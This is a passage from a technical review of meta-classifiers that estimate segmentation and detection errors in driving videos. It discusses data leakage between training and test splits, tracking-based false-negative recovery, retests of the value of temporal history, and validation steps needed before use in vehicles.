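Gradient boosting also overfitted on VIPER, which has many more training segments per input. A VIPER frame supplies 45 inputs, so there are about 54 training segments per input even with the longest history. The group attributes the overfitting to gradient boosting's well-known need for large amounts of data. Repetition could be another cause, because the thousands of segments come from only 13 videos and the same objects recur across frames. In later work, Maag left pedestrian videos at 30 frames per second out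 of the tests because consecutive images were so similar that the meta models overfitted badly.

### The same car in training and test

Repetition may also inflate the test results. If the group split the data by segment, the same parked car could appear in the training set in one frame and in the test set a tenth of a second later. A flexible meta model could then score well partly by memorizing the car.

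The paper and the thesis describe a random sample of segments and a random split, and neither mentions keeping the frames of a video together. For the single-frame method, Rottmann and colleagues write in their overview that they split "the set of all predicted segments". The split in the video study was therefore very probably by segment as well.

A rough calculation shows how often this would matter on VIPER. If the 38,000 segments were sampled uniformly from the 251,368, each segment had a 10.6% chance of landing in the training set. For a test segment from an object tracked for 20 frames, about the average for larger segments, the chance that at least one of the object's other 19 appearances was in the training set is 1 − 0.894¹⁹, or 88%. For an object tracked for four frames, it is 29%.

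The overlap could also distort the comparisons between models. With the full history, two rows for the same car in consecutive frames share data from ten frames, which makes the car easier to recognise than from a single frame. Gradient boosting can memorise such patterns more easily than a linear model. A split by segment might therefore favour both long histories and gradient boosting, though nobody has measured by how much.

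The KITTI results with real labels are less affected by similarity between training and test segments. There is one labelled image for every 86 frames, or about every nine seconds, so if the labels are spread evenly, few objects appear in two labelled images. Segments from the same image, with the same light and street, can still be split between the training and test sets. Training with pseudo ground truth makes the problem worse, because a training segment can come from the frame just before a test image.

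Other researchers treat this as a known hazard. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) uses consecutive driving frames on either side of a split as an example of data leakage. *FLINT* (2026), which presents a system that judges which ground a vehicle can cross, splits its data by drive because a split by frame would "report inflated performance". The choice can change a study's conclusions. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested a laser-based car detector on KITTI and another dataset. When they counted every frame as independent, they could show that the detector missed some of its performance targets under new conditions, but when they counted whole recordings instead, they had too few to show whether it met any target.

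The same caution applies to the error margins on VIPER. The best AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.56 points over the ten runs, but every run reshuffles segments from the same 13 videos, so this figure is a poor guide to how the meta model would do on a new street. A 2023 retest, *Temporal Performance Prediction for Deep Convolutional Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, again used ten random splits of 38,000 segments, from only five video folders. With 13 VIPER videos, the group could have avoided the overlap by testing on whole videos left out of training, though the results would have been noisier.

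## What later studies show about the method's value and limits

The 2020 experiments left unclear how much a segment's history adds to the information in the current frame. Because neighbouring segments merge and no dataset included their true identities, Maag turned next to instance segmentation, in which a network outlines each car or pedestrian separately, even where they touch.

### Tracking individual objects

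For this follow-up, Maag and colleagues, joined by three co-authors from Volkswagen, used KITTI videos and two networks. YOLACT is a slim design for a single graphics card, and Mask R-CNN aims at high-quality outlines. Both give each object a confidence score. The group added this score to the meta model's input, along with five new measurements, most of which capture change directly:

- shape preservation, which is the overlap between an object's outlines in two successive frames once their centres are aligned
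- the distance between the object's centre and the position that a straight line through its recent centres predicts
- the same comparison for the object's size
- predicted survival time, from a statistical model trained on how long real objects stayed in view
- the ratio of height to width, compared with the average for the class

The full set clearly raised the R² of linear models and small neural networks, but only slightly raised that of gradient boosting, the best meta model in every comparison. The group suspects that gradient boosting overfitted and would gain more with more data. The value of a measurement also depended on the network. Predicted survival time correlated with the IoU at 0.81 for YOLACT, but only at 0.20 for Mask R-CNN.

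KITTI has true identities for cars and pedestrians, so the group could finally test its tracker, in a revised version with stricter matching rules. They compared it with TrackR-CNN, a neural network that detects and tracks objects in one step, and gave both trackers the same detected objects. TrackR-CNN scored 79.93% for overall tracking accuracy and the simple tracker 79.11%. This measure understates the difference in tracking because it also counts missed and false objects, which were the same for both. The simple tracker changed an object's identity 2.35 times per 100 appearances, about one and a half times as often as TrackR-CNN, at 1.53. The simple tracker's result is still respectable for a method that needs no training and works with any network.

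Detectors normally discard every object whose confidence score falls below a threshold. In the most practical experiment, the group instead discarded objects by the meta classifier's probability, using the current frame and five earlier ones. This left up to 44.03% fewer false positives for YOLACT and up to 43.33% fewer for Mask R-CNN, at about the same number of missed objects. But mean average precision, which summarizes detection quality over many thresholds, rose only from 57.04% to 58.22% for YOLACT and fell from 89.87% to 89.83% for Mask R-CNN. The 44% is the largest reduction at any point on the trade-off between false positives and missed objects, whereas average precision depends on the whole trade-off.

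The paper also reports an AUROC of up to 98.78%, ten points above the best 2020 result on KITTI, but the two figures are not comparable because they rest on different definitions of a false positive. The paper counts an object as a false positive if its IoU is below 0.5, as is usual in object detection, and lets each real object match only one prediction. The 2020 definition included only segments with an IoU of zero. Maag's thesis applies both definitions to the same objects and so shows how much the difference matters. MOT is a set of videos from pedestrian areas and shopping malls.

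| AUROC | False positive if IoU < 0.5 | False positive if IoU = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, Mask R-CNN | 99.04% | 95.38% |
| KITTI, YOLACT | 99.30% | 96.20% |
| MOT, Mask R-CNN | 98.25% | 88.74% |
| MOT, YOLACT | 96.22% | 90.68% |

The definition alone changes the AUROC by 3 to 10 points. The rest of the lead over the 2020 results could come from the new measurements, the different networks or the choice of objects, since cars and pedestrians are only two of the 19 classes in the earlier test.

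The object-level results may be more trustworthy in one respect, because the group may have kept whole stretches of video together when splitting the data. The accuracy for YOLACT was 92.62%, with a standard deviation of 2.48 points over ten runs. If the group had assigned the roughly 2,600 test objects one by one, chance would account for only about 0.5 points. The larger spread suggests that they kept stretches together, although the paper does not describe the split in enough detail to be sure. That would make it harder for a meta model to score well by memorising a parked car. It would also mean that performance varies noticeably from street to street.

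### Using gaps in a track to find missed objects

Filtering false positives more accurately can also reduce missed objects, because the system can then keep more of the doubtful detections. In the object-level experiment, this cut misses by up to 15.70% at about the same number of false positives. Around 3,000 misses remained for YOLACT. Maag's examples include two pedestrians on a pavement and a parked car right beside the camera car.

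Maag (2021), in *False Negative Reduction in Video Instance Segmentation using Uncertainty Estimates*, went after these directly. If an object that the tracker has followed suddenly disappears, the network may have overlooked it. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It checks that the tracker has recorded at least two earlier positions of the object and last saw it no more than ten frames ago, which is one second on KITTI.
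2. It fits a straight line to the earlier positions and predicts where the object should be now.
3. It copies the object's last known outline to that place.
4. It drops the copy if an existing object almost exactly covers it, or if it lies mostly in a part of the image without labels.
5. A meta classifier judges the copies and the network's own detections together, and removes those that are probably false.

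The last step is essential because the algorithm cannot distinguish a missed car from one that has driven out of view. The algorithm increased the number of objects by 57% to 76%, depending on the network and dataset, and many of the added copies were wrong. Copies have no softmax output, so the meta classifier uses other inputs, including size, position, earlier scores and the object's distance, which a separate network estimates from the image.

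Maag compared the whole procedure with an ordinary score threshold. Precision is the share of detections that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the system detects. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes both across all thresholds, and a larger area is better.

| Area under the precision-recall curve | Score, match at IoU ≥ 0.5 | Maag's method, match at IoU ≥ 0.5 | Score, match at any overlap | Maag's method, match at any overlap |
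|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, Mask R-CNN | 91.17% | 92.35% | 94.99% | 95.39% |
| KITTI, YOLACT | 78.58% | 81.43% | 83.87% | 87.78% |
| MOT, Mask R-CNN | 77.45% | 79.05% | 89.85% | 89.48% |
| MOT, YOLACT | 62.32% | 63.73% | 76.11% | 81.77% |

The procedure helped most with YOLACT, which had more gaps to fill. For Mask R-CNN on MOT, it did slightly worse than the score when the required IoU was 0.3 or lower. The thesis repeats the test with the matching rule from semantic segmentation, which lets one prediction match several real objects. Under this rule, when any overlap counts as a match, the loss grows to almost three points, from 97.27% with the score to 94.40% with the procedure.

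The comparison both replaces the score with a meta classifier and adds copied outlines, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from filling gaps. The meta classifier had already helped without the copies, and the copies themselves seem to have closed few gaps. In a separate count made before the filtering step, they reduced the number of times a real object switched between detected and undetected from 379 to 352 for YOLACT on KITTI, and from 189 to 186 for Mask R-CNN.

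The test also leaves out objects that the network never found and, for the others, the frames before it first found them. These make up as much as 17.62% of the real objects for YOLACT, but at most 2.19% for Mask R-CNN. Leaving them out is reasonable for judging the algorithm, which cannot act without a track, but it means the test does not cover cases such as a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van.

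### A retest with and without the history

The clearest test of the history itself came in 2023, when Laura Fieback, two of her Volkswagen colleagues and Gottschalk returned to semantic segmentation and VIPER in *Temporal Performance Prediction for Deep Convolutional Long Short-Term Memory Networks*. Their segmentation network takes the labelled images of ten past frames as input and predicts the labelled image of the next one. They trained a weaker version, with a mean IoU of 79.45%, and a stronger one with 82.82%.

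The results for the weaker network can be used to compare gradient boosting on the original measurements from the current frame alone with gradient boosting that also uses those from ten earlier frames. The 2020 tables left out this comparison. The margins are standard deviations over ten runs.

| Gradient boosting, weaker network | AUROC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 94.54% ± 0.44 | 74.04% ± 0.52 |
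| With ten earlier frames | 94.99% ± 0.35 | 74.00% ± 0.65 |

The history made no difference to R². It raised the AUROC by 0.45 points, about as much as the result varies between runs. The gain may still be real, because averaging over ten runs makes a difference of this size easier to detect, but the runs all draw on the same five video folders.

Linear regression did benefit from earlier frames, as its best R² rose from 66.85% with one frame to 69.15% with a history when it also received measurements of the network's internal memory. In the 2020 results, linear models also gained more than gradient boosting from earlier frames on VIPER. A history seems to make up for some of the weakness of a simple meta model, while a flexible one can do nearly as well with the current frame alone.

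The network in the retest already uses ten past frames to make its prediction, so its uncertainty may reflect some of the information the tracker would otherwise add. The history might help more with an ordinary network that sees one image at a time, so the retest is limited evidence about such networks.

### Do better networks make errors harder to spot?

With the full history, gradient boosting reached an R² of 74.00% for the weaker network but only 68.27% for the stronger one. The single-frame study on Cityscapes had shown the same pattern. One harmless explanation is that a better network produces fewer poor segments, so there is less variation in IoU for the meta model to explain. This accounts for about half of the drop. The predictions also became slightly worse, with the typical error growing from 0.153 to 0.161 on the IoU scale.

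This trend, which would make a monitor less accurate as the network it checks improves, does not hold everywhere. *Uncertainty and Prediction Quality Estimation for Semantic Segmentation via Graph Neural Networks* (Heinert, Tilgner and colleagues, 2024) compares a strong network, with a mean IoU of 83.45% on Cityscapes, and one deliberately trained on only 50 images, which reached 46.29%. Single-frame gradient boosting detected false positives far better for the strong network, with an AUROC of 95.95% against 84.46%. However, detecting false positives is a different task from predicting the IoU, and the gap between these two networks is much wider than in the 2023 study. A developer would have to measure the monitor's accuracy again for every new version of the network.

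Heinert and colleagues, including Rottmann, also tried adding measurements of neighbouring segments to the meta model's inputs, since a segment labelled as a person but surrounded by sky is probably a mistake. This raised the AUROC by up to 1.78 points, which is more than history added in the 2023 retest, and it requires no tracker. The gain may be slightly overstated because they chose the designs of their meta models using the same Cityscapes validation images they tested on.

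### Where the video method stands now

Later work has mostly adopted the single-frame idea without using information from earlier frames. *False Positive Detection and Prediction Quality Estimation for LiDAR Point Cloud Segmentation* (2021), by Colling, Rottmann, Gottschalk and colleagues, applies it to lidar, with an AUROC of up to 91.16% and an R² of up to 66.69%. *MetaToken* (2024) uses meta classification to detect hallucinated objects in image descriptions generated by vision-language models, and *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) builds on that detector to reduce these hallucinations.

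No outside group seems to have published a test of the full 2020 method. In the closest study, *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) tested another way to use earlier frames, on Cityscapes and VIPER. They shifted a network's predictions for past frames to line up with the current one and treated them as extra votes. They found this useful in some settings but often not worth doing, because it needs earlier frames and an estimate of how every pixel has moved. The Wuppertal tracker doesn't need the motion estimate, so this objection applies to it only in part.

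Recent work on video also offers alternatives to hand-designed measurements. *Boosting Unsupervised Video Instance Segmentation with Automatic Quality-Guided Self-Training* (2025) trains a neural network to estimate the quality of each object's outline, one frame at a time, to select training data. The network gave no meaningful output when it received only the final outline, but worked once it received the raw values used to produce that outline. This supports the original premise that a network's uncertainty contains information about its errors.

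Other researchers try to make the segmentation steadier. *Spatio-Temporal Attention for Consistent Video Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving* (2026) measures how well the predicted labels in each frame agree with those in the previous frame after allowing for motion. This needs no ground truth, but it measures stability rather than correctness, so a tree trunk labelled as a person in every frame gets a perfect score. If networks flicker less, flicker over past frames will also reveal fewer of their errors.

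### What to check before using it in a vehicle

The 2020 method evaluates only what the network predicted, so a developer has to measure missed objects separately. That measurement should include the objects and frames that Maag's 2021 test left out and, most importantly, how long the network takes to first detect a pedestrian. Lidar could help if it detects something where the camera's labels show empty road. But the lidar version of the meta classifier also evaluates only predicted segments, so it would not flag these cases by itself.

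The criterion for a false positive needs to be stricter than an IoU of zero. In Maag's data for YOLACT on MOT, including the copied outlines, 26,153 objects had an IoU below 0.5, but only 3,736 had an IoU of zero. A zero-IoU criterion would count six out of seven of these poor detections as genuine. In *Uncertainty estimates for semantic segmentation*, Küchler, Kröll and colleagues (2024) applied the single-frame method to photographs of damaged cars for ControlExpert, a company that handles motor insurance claims. They accepted a segment if more than half of its pixels were correct. This ignores how much of the real object the segment covers, which is fine for locating a dent but less so for judging how far a pedestrian extends into the lane.

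In their study, the filter had an AUROC of 91.5% and cut wrongly predicted car parts from 6.3 to 1.4 per photograph, but it also reduced correct ones from 11.2 to 10.6. Losing an occasional correct part is acceptable in an insurance office, where a person can check the doubtful cases. At levels of driving automation where nobody is watching the road, the same mistake could remove a correctly detected pedestrian.

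A vehicle could respond to a flag by slowing down instead of deleting the segment, but false alarms would then be the problem. The VIPER videos contain about 46 genuine segments per frame. If a monitor wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would raise about 23 false alarms per second at 10 frames per second, many of them repeats for the same object. The developer would have to choose a threshold for each class, ignore segments too small or distant to matter, and report how many false positives and false alarms remain.

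It is less clear how well the method works in conditions that the training data did not include. The group, like Küchler and colleagues and Heinert and colleagues, trained and tested each meta model on the same dataset and the same network. Küchler and colleagues found that filtering helped almost as much in poor lighting, improving the mean IoU by 14 points on underexposed photographs and 17 on well-exposed ones, but their test photographs came from the same business as the training ones. Smith and Ferrie found "massive performance losses" in detecting failures when they trained networks on real streets and tested them on simulated ones, and the reverse. They studied other uncertainty measures and graded whole images, so the size of the loss may not carry over to this method. To measure it, a developer would need to hold out entire cities and weather conditions from training.

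The detection of objects from unfamiliar classes needs to be tested separately. A segmentation network can be trained to react more strongly to such objects, but this produces many false alarms. *Neural Network Meta Classifier* (2024) removes these with a meta classifier trained on known examples of unfamiliar objects. Checking whether such a filter would also keep kinds of objects missing from those examples requires a test set that includes them.

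Changing the network can also invalidate a meta model. Mean entropy ranged from 0 to 1 for semantic segments on KITTI, but it was always above 0.9 for objects from Mask R-CNN, because that network calculates its pixel probabilities differently. A meta model that had learned from the semantic segments to treat high entropy as a sign of unreliability would rate every Mask R-CNN object as unreliable.
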